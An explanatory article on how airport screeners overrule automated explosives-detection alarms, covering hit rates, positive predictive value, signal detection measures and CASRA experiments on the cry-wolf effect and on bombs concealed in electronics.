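# When airport screeners overrule automated explosives detection

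## What the machine reports and how a screener can overrule it

Many airport X-ray machines run software (the detector) that searches each image of a passenger's bag for explosives. The detector is usually abbreviated as EDS (explosives detection system) on machines for hold baggage and EDSCB on machines for cabin baggage. When it finds material that could be explosive, it raises an alarm, shown on the image as a coloured frame or patch. Otherwise it reports the bag as clear.

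A security officer, or screener, may be able to override either result. At some checkpoints, the screener may study an alarm, decide that the marked object is harmless and release the bag unopened. A screener may also stop a bag that the detector passed. Airports have a reason to let screeners clear alarms, since detectors raise far more false alarms than true ones and searching every marked bag takes time. The risk is that a screener who clears false alarms all day will also clear a true one.

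Much of the public evidence comes from one group, Adrian Schwaninger and his colleagues at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland and at CASRA, a Zurich research centre that also makes training software for screeners. Governments keep most of the detailed procedures secret.

### Two bags, from scan to release

The image a screener sees of a cabin bag depends on the age of the machine, as Merks and Schwaninger explain in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019). Older machines show the bag from one viewpoint. Multi-view machines show it from two and have a detector that puts coloured frames around suspicious areas. The newest machines use computed tomography (CT), as hospital scanners do, to build a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate and, on most models, slice. Their detector colours the suspicious material instead of putting a frame around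 it.

The screener searches the image for guns, knives, bombs and other banned items and decides within seconds whether to clear the bag. Screeners can do this away from the belt; CASRA's *Science & Security* (2023) describes officers who inspect cabin-bag images remotely.

If there is no alarm and the screener finds nothing, the passenger picks up the bag. If there is an alarm, the next step depends on the country. Under on-screen resolution, the screener examines the marked area and may clear it from the image alone. Under automatic referral (the research papers call it "automated decision"), every alarmed bag goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of it. A second officer then tests the bag for traces of explosive or opens it by hand. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* that airports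 should consider automatic referral.

The January 2023 version of the European Union's aviation security regulation requires that either a screener view each X-ray image of a cabin bag or "auto clear software" analyse it, and that screeners resolve all alarms to their own satisfaction (European Commission, 2023). More detailed provisions are in a separate decision that the Commission does not publish.

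A conveyor carries each hold bag from check-in through the machine. If the detector clears the bag, it normally goes on to the aircraft without a screener looking at the image. If the detector raises an alarm, a screener in another room examines the image and decides whether the bag needs further inspection. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2008) described this arrangement at airports whose machines are built into the baggage conveyor system. The screener also has a narrower task than at the checkpoint and looks only for bombs, because passengers cannot reach guns or knives in the hold during the flight.

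At Punta Gorda airport in Florida, nearly 95% of checked bags pass without additional screening and staff have to touch fewer than 1%, according to the trade magazine Airport Improvement (2026). Officers there therefore override more than four alarms in five by clearing the bag from its image.

A hold-baggage screener can clear a bag the machine flagged but can't reject one it cleared, because no one sees that bag's image. The same is true of any cabin bag that auto-clear software releases without human review.

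### Material and shape

The detector and the screener use different evidence to assess the same bag. Explosives detection is what CASRA calls material-based. The software estimates properties such as density from how the contents absorb X-rays, then compares them with those of known explosives. It does not use an object's appearance or purpose. Many harmless items, including some foods, have properties similar enough to those of explosives to set off an alarm.

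Screeners look for recognisable objects. An improvised explosive device (IED) has an explosive charge, a detonator, a trigger and a power source, usually with wires between them, and screeners learn in training to spot these parts. A bare explosive is explosive material without the other parts of a bomb, and Merks and Schwaninger point out that it can be hard to tell from any other organic mass. They show an X-ray image of one cabin bag with three alarms, one true and two false.

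A screener who clears an alarm because the marked area shows no wires or detonator has checked for a bomb, but the alarm was about a material. Finding no bomb parts is good evidence against a complete IED but poor evidence against a bare explosive. Visual clearance is therefore better justified for hold baggage, where screeners search for complete devices, than at a cabin checkpoint, where a bare explosive also counts as a threat because someone could combine it with other parts after the checkpoint.

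A screener may also recognise the parts of a device in a bag that the detector passed. David Huegli, writing in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), advises screeners to keep looking for IEDs themselves, even where every bag that sets off the alarm goes to secondary search, because detectors miss some that a person can find.

CASRA's *Science & Security* (2026) summarises an experiment in which screeners found bombs in hold baggage more reliably with three-dimensional images than with flat ones, especially in cluttered bags, with no significant change in their false-alarm rate. Explosives detectors do not check for guns or knives, but software that recognises these by shape is coming into use, and the European Commission (2023) has amended its rules to cover it under the name "automated prohibited items detection".

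### Overrides, and agreement with a wrong verdict

Two possible verdicts and two possible decisions make four combinations. Whether each turns out well depends on what is in the bag.

| Detector | Screener | Relation | If the bag holds an explosive | If the bag is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Rejects | Agreement | Threat goes to search | Needless search |
| Alarm | Clears | **Override** | Threat released | Needless search avoided |
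| Clear verdict | Passes | Agreement | Threat released (omission error) | Correct release |
| Clear verdict | Rejects | **Override** | Threat found despite the detector | Needless search |

An explosive can get through in two of these rows. In one, the detector finds it but the screener dismisses the alarm. In the other, both the detector and the screener miss it, which researchers call an omission error. Only the first is an override. Automatic referral prevents screeners from dismissing alarms, but it doesn't prevent omission errors, because there is no alarm to refer.

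*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) traces the two failures to opposite experiences with the detector. After many false alarms, screeners learn to disregard alarms, including true ones (the cry-wolf effect). They also learn to stop checking the bags a detector clears if it seldom misses a threat. A detector that often gives false alarms but seldom misses can have both effects on the same screener.

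Counts of how often screeners agree with or override the detector don't record their reasons, so they can mislead when a bag contains a gun or knife. If the detector clears a bag and the screener rejects it because of a knife, the decision counts as an override, even though the two don't disagree, since the detector reported only on explosives. The detector may also mark a harmless object in a bag that has a knife elsewhere, an alarm that *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems on human–machine system performance* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) calls a miscue. A screener who rejects that bag is counted as agreeing with the detector, but may well have rejected it because of the knife.

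### How researchers count

The hit rate is the share of bags containing a threat that the detector marks or the screener rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that are marked or rejected. Either rate can describe the detector alone, the screener alone or the two working together, and these figures are easy to confuse. For example, a detector may have a hit rate of 86% while the detector and screener together have a much lower one.

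Compliance is the share of alarmed bags that the screener rejects. Reliance is the share of bags with a clear verdict that the screener passes. As the 2022 and 2025 experiments define them, both measures count correct and incorrect verdicts together, so high compliance is not necessarily good. A screener with 100% compliance rejects every bag that sets off a false alarm, while a perfect screener with a poor detector would show low compliance. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true.

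Sensitivity and criterion come from signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. Suppose every image gives the screener some amount of evidence for a threat. Images with threats give more on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity describes how far apart the groups lie for a given screener. The criterion is the amount of evidence the screener requires before rejecting a bag. A screener who lowers the criterion gets more hits and more false alarms, with no gain in skill. The usual measure of sensitivity is

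d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

In theory d′ stays put when only the criterion moves. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that in baggage screening it does not. They had 31 professional screeners inspect images under two instructions, one to decide normally and one to reject more readily. Under the second instruction d′ fell, as if the screeners had become less able. A second experiment, in which 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision, pointed the same way. A possible reason is that threats vary in difficulty, so that the evidence spreads more widely for bags with threats than for harmless ones. The researchers recommend reporting a second measure that allows for the unequal spread:

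dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)], with s = 0.5

The correction can be large. If one screener has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and another has 90% and 20%, the first is clearly better by d′ (2.5 against 2.1). By dₐ they are about equal (2.1 against 2.2), and the second is just more willing to reject bags. An alarm can also make a screener more willing to reject a bag without making them more perceptive, so a change in d′ between aided and unaided screening may not reflect a change in perception.

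### Ten thousand bags

In this example, 100 of 10,000 bags hold simulated explosives, and the detector has a hit rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) used these rates for one simulated detector, designed to resemble the multi-view machines then in service.

The detector marks 86 of the 100 bags with explosives and misses 14. It also marks 20% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 1,980. The PPV is therefore 86 out of 2,066 alarms, or about 4%, which means the screener sees 23 false alarms for every true one.

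Of the 7,934 clear verdicts, 14 are wrong, or about one in 570. A screener who tracks the results will therefore correctly conclude that alarms are nearly always wrong and clear verdicts nearly always right. This happens even though the machine is working properly, because harmless bags outnumber the others 99 to 1, so false alarms on a fifth of the harmless bags exceed correct alarms on most of the others.

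The example now adds a screener who may resolve alarms on screen, with figures invented to show how the measures fit together. The screener rejects 70 of the 86 bags with true alarms and 200 of the 1,980 with false alarms. Among the bags the machine cleared, the screener finds 5 of the 14 missed explosives and needlessly rejects 80 harmless bags.

| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 270 of 2,066 alarmed bags rejected | 13% |
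| Reliance | 7,849 of 7,934 bags with a clear verdict passed | 99% |
| Hit rate, detector alone | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| Hit rate, detector and screener | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| False-alarm rate, detector alone | 1,980 of 9,900 | 20% |
| False-alarm rate, detector and screener | 280 of 9,900 | 2.8% |

This screener overrides the detector 1,881 times and is right in 1,785 of those cases, or 95%. But the two together find fewer explosives than the detector would have found alone, because the screener dismisses 16 true alarms and finds only 5 explosives the detector missed. When almost every alarm is false, almost anyone who clears alarms will usually be right. The share of correct overrides is therefore a weak guide to safety, and it is more useful to know how many of the true alarms the screener upholds.

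The screener also reduces the number of bags sent to secondary search to 355. If every alarm were referred automatically, and the screener performed the same on bags the machine cleared, 2,151 bags would be sent, including 91 of the 100 with explosives. Much of the dispute over who should resolve alarms is about how many more searches an airport will accept to catch those 16 bags.

### When real bombs are almost absent

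One bag in a hundred is a plausible rate for simulated explosives at a checkpoint. For real ones it is wildly too high. The general formula, with h for the detector's hit rate, f for its false-alarm rate and p for the share of bags that hold an explosive, is

PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, this is roughly (h/f) × p. The detector in the example has an h/f of 4.3, so an alarm makes an explosive about 4.3 times as likely as it was before the scan. If one bag in a million held a bomb, about one alarm in 230,000 would be for a real bomb.

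Far fewer than one in a million airline passengers carry a bomb. Airlines carry billions of passengers a year, so even that rate would mean thousands of bombs. *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems Based on Transmission X-ray* lists the three deadliest incidents with explosives on board aircraft in the last 40 years: Air India Flight 182 in 1985, Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and Metrojet Flight 9268 in 2015, which together killed 823 people. For a screener on an ordinary shift, the chance that a given alarm marks a real bomb is practically zero.

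Better detectors raise the PPV, but slowly. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger give hit rates of 75–90% and false-alarm rates of 6–20% for multi-view machines that meet the European standard for leaving laptops in bags. If 2% of bags contain explosives, the best rates in both ranges yield a PPV of 23%. Hügli and colleagues concluded that screeners need clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever the PPV is below 50%. If 1% of bags contain explosives, a detector with an 86% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate under 0.9% to reach a PPV of 50%. CASRA reported in 2021 that CT machines might achieve false-alarm rates below 5%.

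Experiments show screeners explosives more often than checkpoints do, because researchers need enough targets to measure performance. In the 2020 experiment, the same detector had a PPV of 30%, which at these rates implies that about nine in a hundred images contained explosives. Screeners in the experiment therefore had much better reason to believe an alarm than screeners at a checkpoint do.

### Where the targets come from

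Nearly all the explosives that screeners see at work are tests. In threat image projection (TIP), software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know which bags have an inserted threat and learns afterwards whether the decision was right. In covert testing, someone takes a simulated weapon or explosive through the checkpoint. According to CASRA, TIP and covert testing together raise the share of images with simulated explosives to about 1–2%, and TIP raises the share with any prohibited article to about 2–4%.

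Without such tests, screeners would have almost no targets to find. People who search for very rare things become less inclined to report them, and they miss more of them. The tests also give screeners feedback they otherwise lack. When a screener clears an alarm on an ordinary bag, the bag goes on the plane and nobody opens it to check, so an airport has no direct way to count its wrong overrides. Most evidence on wrong overrides therefore comes from simulators, where the experimenter knows what is in every bag.

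Many countries require TIP. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose TIP hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. That rate covers every kind of projected threat on older single-view machines, so it doesn't measure how well screeners find explosives or handle alarms. It may also overstate their skill if some projections are recognizable as fake. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. According to the ratings, 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or a scenario no attacker would choose. Most of these images had threats projected onto loose items in trays. Among images with threats projected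 onto actual bags, 8% had such problems.

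## An experiment with three detectors: compliance and false alarms

In 2020, Hügli and colleagues used a simulator to test how 122 airport screeners worked with three different detectors. Each X-ray image showed a cabin bag from two viewpoints about 90 degrees apart, and some of the bags contained a gun, a knife, an IED or a bare explosive. The detectors marked possible explosives with red frames, and the screeners used on-screen resolution.

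Talks with aviation authorities led to the choice of detectors. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues had found that screeners using older single-view machines dismissed many true alarms on bare explosives. According to CASRA, the authorities wanted to know whether the same happens with multi-view machines, which more airports use. The researchers also wanted to know whether screener and machine together would do better if the detector gave fewer false alarms.

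### The three detectors

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 30% | 1.9 |
| Low-alarm | 60% | 5% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 30% | 0.8 |

The d′ values are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates. The standard detector is the one from the example of ten thousand bags. The low-alarm detector is equally good at telling explosives from harmless material, but it is set to require more evidence before raising an alarm, so it gives a quarter as many false alarms and misses far more explosives. In favour of this setting, CASRA argues that a 60% chance of detection might be enough to deter terrorists, who have often chosen methods with a low risk of being caught. It also cites computer simulations which indicated that, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, a checkpoint could test every bag that set off an alarm for traces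 of explosive without holding up the queue.

The risk-based detector is the standard one, switched on for only a quarter of the bags. In the scenario behind it, the airport would choose those bags from information about the passenger and the flight. A quarter of 86% is about 21%, and a quarter of 20% is 5%. The PPV stays at 30%, because switching the detector off for the other bags removes true and false alarms in the same proportion. (At a real airport the PPV would rise if the passenger information pointed to the right bags. The simulated rates assume that it doesn't.)

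This design separates how often false alarms occur from the share of alarms that are false, two things that usually go together. The standard detector gives four times as many false alarms as the risk-based one, but an alarm from either is equally likely to be true. The low-alarm and risk-based detectors give false alarms equally often, but an alarm from the low-alarm detector is more likely to be true. If the number of false alarms wears screeners down, compliance should be lowest with the standard detector. If screeners respond to the chance that an alarm is true, compliance should be highest with the low-alarm detector and about equal with the other two.

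Hügli and colleagues also concluded that accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor description of a detector on its own. With explosives in about nine images out of a hundred, their standard detector is right about 81% of the time and their risk-based one about 88%, even though the risk-based detector misses four explosives in five and the standard one misses only one in seven. Harmless bags are so common that a detector can reach high accuracy by seldom raising an alarm.

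### What the screeners did

Screeners rejected 28% of the bags marked by the standard detector, 32% of those marked by the risk-based detector and 48% of those marked by the low-alarm detector. Compliance therefore rose with the positive predictive value (PPV) and changed little with the number of false alarms.

Screeners did well with guns and IEDs but had more trouble with knives and bare explosives. With each of the three detectors, they found between 79% and 88% of the IEDs, many of them without the help of an alarm. The risk-based detector marked only 21 of every 100 IEDs, but the screeners using it found at least 79. Even if they found all 21 marked IEDs, they must also have found at least 58 of the 79 unmarked ones, or 73%.

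The screeners rated their confidence as high for IEDs and lower for bare explosives, in line with how well they could find each without help. CASRA explains the detector's small benefit for IEDs by saying that people who do a task well are confident and rely more on their own judgement than on the machine. For bare explosives, the standard and low-alarm detectors brought large gains over unaided screening.

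The gains could have been larger still, because screeners using the standard detector dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Suppose 100 bags each contain a bare explosive and the detector marks 86 of them, in line with its overall hit rate. The screeners would uphold about 43 of those alarms. Even if they also found all 14 unmarked explosives, which is very unlikely, they would stop only 57 bags. Automatic referral would send at least 86 bags to secondary search with the standard detector, and at least 60 with the low-alarm detector. A detector that misses two explosives in five could therefore do as well on bare explosives, if screeners were not allowed to clear its alarms, as the standard detector does when they are.

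Screeners often overrode the machine on the targets they were less sure about, even though an unsure person might be expected to defer to it. The image of a bare explosive gives the screener little reason to believe the alarm, and since 70% of the standard detector's alarms were false, a guess that the marked object is harmless will usually be right.

The same readiness to clear alarms led screeners to clear most of the false ones. Their own false-alarm rate was only slightly higher with a detector than without one. The rate was about the same for all three detectors, although the standard one marked four times as many harmless bags as either of the others. CASRA calls this an efficiency advantage of the cry-wolf effect.

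### Why compliance close to the PPV proves little

Compliance with each detector came out within two percentage points of its PPV: 28% and 32% against 30%, and 48% against 50%. CASRA points out the match and links it to the cry-wolf effect. But a match of this kind can come about in very different ways. If T is the share of true alarms that a screener upholds and F the share of false alarms, then

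compliance = PPV × T + (1 − PPV) × F

Take 100 alarms from a detector with a PPV of 30%, so that 30 are true and 70 false.

| Screener | True alarms upheld (of 30) | False alarms upheld (of 70) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alarm correctly | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Dismisses half of the true alarms | 15 | 15 | 30% |
| Rejects three alarmed bags in ten at random | 9 | 21 | 30% |

All three comply at exactly the PPV, although one makes no mistakes and another doesn't look at the image. Compliance equals the PPV whenever a screener dismisses as many true alarms as they uphold false ones, whether that number is zero or 21. A compliance of 28% with a PPV of 30% is therefore not evidence of a cry-wolf effect on its own, because it is equally consistent with near-perfect judgement.

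Screeners in the CASRA experiment upheld true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't deciding at random. They weren't perfect either, because they dismissed some alarms on bare explosives. Both findings come from looking at true alarms separately, which the overall figure doesn't do.

Overall compliance also depends on what share of a detector's alarms are true, which makes it hard to compare between detectors. A screener who always upholds 70% of true alarms and 10% of false ones would comply with 28% of alarms at a PPV of 30%, and with 40% at a PPV of 50%. Compliance rises by 12 points even though the screener trusts both detectors equally. The rise in the experiment was 20 points, so a good part of it could have come from the changed mix of alarms.

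The reverse can also happen, with people changing what they do while the overall rate barely moves. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk put 44 students in charge of quality control at a simulated chemical plant. For each alert, the students had to decide whether to repair a container, which they had no means of checking. Some students saw only one kind of alert, while others saw alerts sorted into two or three grades by how likely they were to be true. Each system gave 68 alerts, and the students responded to 38 of them with the single alert, 28 with two grades and 29 with three. These differences were not statistically significant. However, the number of wrong decisions fell significantly with each added grade, because students with graded alerts responded to all of the most reliable alerts and ignored most of the least reliable.

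### Separating true alarms from false ones

Comparing the standard and risk-based detectors avoids the problem of the changing mix, because they have the same PPV and therefore the same proportions of true and false alarms. Any difference in compliance between them must come from the screeners' behavior, and the difference was small (28% versus 32%). A fourfold increase in both true and false alarms had little effect on the overall compliance rate, though T could still have fallen while F rose, or the reverse.

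For the standard detector, the other results narrow the possible values of T and F. Screeners upheld about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. The detector marked 86 of every 100 IEDs, and screeners found at least 79. Even if they found all 14 that the detector missed, they must have upheld at least 65 of the 86 alarms, or 76%. If IEDs and bare explosives accounted for equal numbers of true alarms, T was between 63% and 75%. For overall compliance to be 28%, F must then have been between 8% and 13%.

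These are estimates from rounded figures, and they assume that the detector marked both kinds of explosive equally often. They are still much more informative than the 28%. The screeners were at least four times as likely to uphold a true alarm as a false one, so they were using information in the images. They also dismissed between a quarter and three-eighths of the true alarms, and most of those were on bare explosives.

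A cry-wolf effect means that screeners dismiss a true alarm because earlier alarms were false. A test would check whether screeners dismiss more alarms on the same explosives, marked by both detectors, when false alarms are more common. CASRA reports that screeners ignored many true alarms, "especially" with the standard detector, as the cry-wolf explanation predicts. But it gives the share ignored, about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, only for that detector.

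The overall compliance with the low-alarm detector isn't enough to determine how often screeners upheld its true alarms. With a PPV of 50% and a compliance of 48%, the percentages of true and false alarms upheld must add up to 96%. If screeners upheld 10% of the false alarms, they upheld 86% of the true ones, a clear improvement on the standard detector. If they upheld 30% of the false alarms, they upheld only 66% of the true ones, about the same as with the standard detector. In the second case, the more believable detector would have made screeners more willing to accept any alarm, true or false, with little effect on how often they made the dangerous error of overriding a true one.

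The standard detector also marked more of the explosives than the low-alarm detector did (86% compared with 60%), so at least some of its true alarms were ones the low-alarm detector did not give. If those extra alarms were on objects that are hard to recognise, screeners would dismiss a larger share of the standard detector's true alarms even if false alarms did not influence their decisions.

A screener might also dismiss an alarm on a bare explosive the first time, before any false alarm, because the marked object looks like food. The experiment therefore shows that screeners dismissed a great many true alarms on bare explosives, but it gives weaker evidence that past false alarms were the reason. Hügli and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as "a strong cry-wolf effect". The first finding may be enough for an airport that must choose a procedure, but the cause matters if the airport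 hopes to solve the problem by buying a detector with fewer false alarms. Such a detector will do little for screeners who dismiss alarms because of how the object looks.

### Clear instructions when the PPV is below 50%

Hügli and colleagues want screeners to have a clear instruction when the PPV is below 50%, and CASRA specifies that they should send every alarmed bag to secondary search. CASRA also names automatic referral as an alternative. Both policies refer the same bags, but a screener could still disobey the instruction and clear one.

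CASRA's reason is that clear instructions help to prevent the cry-wolf effect, and it cites *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). The paper reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, again using a simulated quality-control task, in which different groups received alarms with PPVs from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alarms, most of those whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less left a significant number unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could check alarms against other data. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work participants had to do.

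So people in a laboratory began to ignore alarms they could not verify when the PPV was roughly 50%. Screeners can verify some of their alarms, because the image is a good check for an IED, though a poor one for a bare explosive. This fits the results for the standard detector, where screeners upheld at least three-quarters of the true alarms on IEDs and only about half of those on bare explosives. The PPV was 30% for both, since a screener looking at a red frame doesn't know which kind of alarm it is. A threshold based on the PPV alone doesn't account for how much the screener can learn from the image.

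Nor does 50% mark the point at which a search becomes worthwhile. If a missed explosive costs M and a needless search costs S, an alarmed bag is worth searching when

PPV × M > (1 − PPV) × S, or PPV > S / (S + M)

The PPV threshold for responding to an alert is 50% only if missing a threat and responding to a false alarm are equally bad. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students lost two points for either mistake. With the single alert, 29 of the 68 alerts were true and 39 were false, so a student would have lost 78 points by responding to all of them and 58 by ignoring them all. Ignoring alarms was therefore the better policy in the experiment, but it is not at a checkpoint. If missing an explosive is a hundred times as bad as opening a bag for nothing, a search is worthwhile whenever the PPV is above about 1%.

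This calculation also makes a rule that applies only below 50% look odd. The higher the PPV, the stronger the case for searching every alarmed bag, because fewer searches are wasted. Leaving the decision to screeners above 50% would make sense only if they could then be relied on to uphold the true alarms. The low-alarm detector had a PPV of 50%, right at the rule's threshold, yet screeners using it had a combined hit rate below the 60% that the detector would have achieved alone. The shortfall must have been in bare explosives, since the screeners found at least 79% of the IEDs.

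Later advice from the same group doesn't depend on the threshold either. In a 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were true, a PPV of 60%, and they still recommended sending every alarmed bag to secondary search. Their main concern this time was that an alarm on a harmless object can lead a screener to miss a knife elsewhere in the bag.

Telling screeners to refer every alarm is less well tested than the problem it is meant to solve. In the 2020 experiment, screeners could resolve alarms on screen with all three detectors, so the results can't show how many they would still have cleared if told to refer every one. The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues varied the PPV, the chance to check an alarm, the effort of checking and the workload. They are good evidence that people ignore unreliable alarms, but only indirect evidence that an instruction would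 stop them. Alarms that are referred automatically don't require such evidence, because screeners can't clear them.

The exact threshold hardly matters at checkpoints, because the PPV there is far from it. With simulated explosives in 1–2% of bags, the low-alarm detector's PPV would be between 11% and 20%, and the standard detector's between 4% and 8%. A CT machine with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a PPV between 15% and 27%. Under the rule, airports using any of these machines should search every bag that sets off an alarm.

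Whether they can do so depends on the false-alarm rate. CASRA considers it impractical to send 20% of all bags to secondary search, about what the standard detector would require. Based on a simulation of checkpoint traffic, it considers 5% feasible without extra staff. A detector set like the low-alarm one would meet that limit, but it would miss 40% of explosives before any screener looks at the image. CASRA noted in 2021 that some multi-view machines with updated software already had hit rates above 80% and false-alarm rates below 10%. With those machines, an airport would have to search up to 10% of harmless bags, half as many as with the standard detector but still up to twice what the simulation found feasible.

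## Bombs hidden in electronic devices: ignored alarms and trusted clear verdicts

Screeners in the 2020 experiment found at least 79% of the IEDs, many of them without an alarm, because they had learned to recognise the parts of a bomb. When an IED is built into a laptop or another electronic device, the electronics hide those parts, so the screener needs the detector's alarm more but is less able to check it.

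Most airports have therefore made passengers take laptops out of their bags and send them through the machine in a tray. EU rules let passengers leave electronics in the bag if the machine's detector meets a high enough standard. Leaving them in speeds up the queue because people unpack less and there are fewer items to scan. London Gatwick and Edinburgh airports now allow this after installing new scanners, according to Airport Industry-News' *Latest Passenger Security News*.

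*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested whether a detector helps screeners find bombs in electronics, and whether it helps less when the electronics stay in the bag.

### Three groups of screeners

The researchers recruited 100 cabin-baggage screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98, because they had accidentally given the other two the same ID number. Nearly half had been in the job for less than a year. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups. The 34 in the unaided group had no detector and saw the electronics in trays. The other 64 worked with a detector and resolved its alarms on screen. Of these, the tray group saw the electronics in trays, and the bag group saw them inside packed bags.

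Each screener judged 384 images and had 15 seconds for each, a limit that many airports use. Sixteen images contained an IED, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all built into electronics. The other 336 were harmless. X-ray experts drew red frames by hand on 12 of the 16 IEDs and on 34 harmless images, to imitate a detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. The false-alarm rate is calculated over all images without explosives, including those with guns and knives. The PPV was 26% in both groups.

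The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate and gave them 56 practice images with feedback. The screeners received no feedback during the test.

### Fewer bombs found than the detector marked

| Decision | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms upheld | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked bombs passed | 60% | 82% |
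| Unmarked harmless images rejected | 9% | 3% |

All the differences between the two groups are statistically significant except the one for false alarms.

The average screener in the bag group upheld 5.5 of the 12 true alarms and found 0.7 of the 4 unmarked bombs, for a joint hit rate of 39% (6.2 of 16 bombs). The average in the tray group was 54% (8.6 of 16). The detector alone had marked 75% (12 of 16). Huegli and colleagues put the shortfall at about 35 percentage points for the bag group and 25 for the tray group, which roughly fits these figures.

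The detector had flagged most of the bombs that screeners missed. In the bag group, screeners missed 9.8 bombs on average, 6.5 by dismissing a true alarm and 3.3 by passing an image with no alarm. The proportions were similar in the tray group.

The tray group didn't even save many searches. Its average screener rejected about 4 of the 34 harmless images with an alarm and 27 of the 302 without one, or 31 to 32 in all. A screener who always followed the detector would have rejected 34 harmless images and found 12 bombs instead of 8.6. The comparison is a little unfair to the screeners because they were also looking for guns and knives, which must have led to some of their needless rejections.

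The detector helped the tray group, which found significantly more bombs than the unaided group. But the tray group also had nearly twice the false-alarm rate, so part of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to reject. There is no such comparison for the bag group, because no one in the experiment saw electronics in bags without a detector. The bag group's hit rate was low, but it might have been much lower without the alarms.

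An earlier experiment makes that likely. Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, tested 80 screeners who had no detector. Half saw laptops and bags separately, and half saw the same bags with the laptops inside. Screeners did much worse with the laptops inside, especially at detecting IEDs. Half of each group could also view the image from five slightly different angles, which helped a little but didn't make up for the loss. For security reasons, the researchers published the size of the differences but not the scores.

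### How often a dismissed alarm hid a bomb

The average screener in the bag group dismissed 54% of the 12 true alarms (about 6.5) and 92% of the 34 false ones (about 31). Roughly one in six (17%) of the 38 or so dismissed alarms were therefore for bombs, compared with about one in seven in the tray group.

Put the other way round, the bag group was right in 83% of the cases in which it overrode an alarm. A screener who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right 74% of the time. To see how much the group's judgement added, one can compare the odds of a bomb before and after the dismissal:

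odds after = odds before × (share of true alarms dismissed / share of false alarms dismissed)

For the bag group, the fraction is 0.54/0.92, or about 0.59. It would be 0 if screeners dismissed only false alarms and 1 if they dismissed alarms at random. A marked image had a 26% chance of containing a bomb before the screener looked at it, and still had a 17% chance after the screener cleared it. The tray group did somewhat better, with a fraction of 0.48.

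A decision to uphold an alarm was much stronger evidence than a decision to clear one, because a bomb hidden in electronics often looks like a harmless device. The bag group upheld 46% of the true alarms and 8% of the false ones. When it upheld an alarm, the odds of a bomb were therefore nearly 6 times higher, which raised the chance from 26% to about 67%.

The factor of 0.59 can also be used to estimate results where explosives are rarer. If 1% of bags contained simulated explosives, as at some checkpoints, and the detector and screeners performed as they did in the bag group, about 8% of alarms would be true. A little under 5% of dismissed alarms, or about one in 22, would hide an explosive. The screeners would be right in 95% of their overrides instead of 83%, even though their judgement had not improved. An alarm from this detector makes a bomb about eight times as likely as before the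 scan, and after a screener dismisses the alarm, a bomb is still nearly five times as likely.

In practice, screeners might dismiss even more alarms if true ones were that rare, so the estimate may overstate their performance. But they may do better than estimated with newer machines, because the experiment used flat images from two viewpoints, and a bomb in electronics could be easier to recognise on a CT scanner.

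### A detector that marked most electronics

In the experiment, the screeners had little reason to believe the alarms. All 34 false alarms were on the 48 images of harmless electronics, so the detector marked 71% of these images, close to the 75% of IEDs it marked. Its overall false-alarm rate was low because it marked none of the 288 harmless images without electronics.

When a screener saw a laptop but no gun or knife, the chance of a bomb was 26% (12 in 46) if the laptop had a red alarm frame and 22% (4 in 18) if it didn't. The alarm made almost no difference because it mostly indicated that the image contained electronics, which the screener could already see.

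The dismissals are easier to understand given how little the frames helped screeners tell bombs from harmless laptops, but they were no safer. The detector marked 12 bombs, and a procedure that sent every marked bag to secondary search would have stopped all 12. The experiment may, however, understate how useful alarms are at a real checkpoint, where many false alarms are on food and other ordinary objects. If a real detector marks harmless laptops less often than this simulated one did, an alarm on a laptop is better evidence of a bomb.

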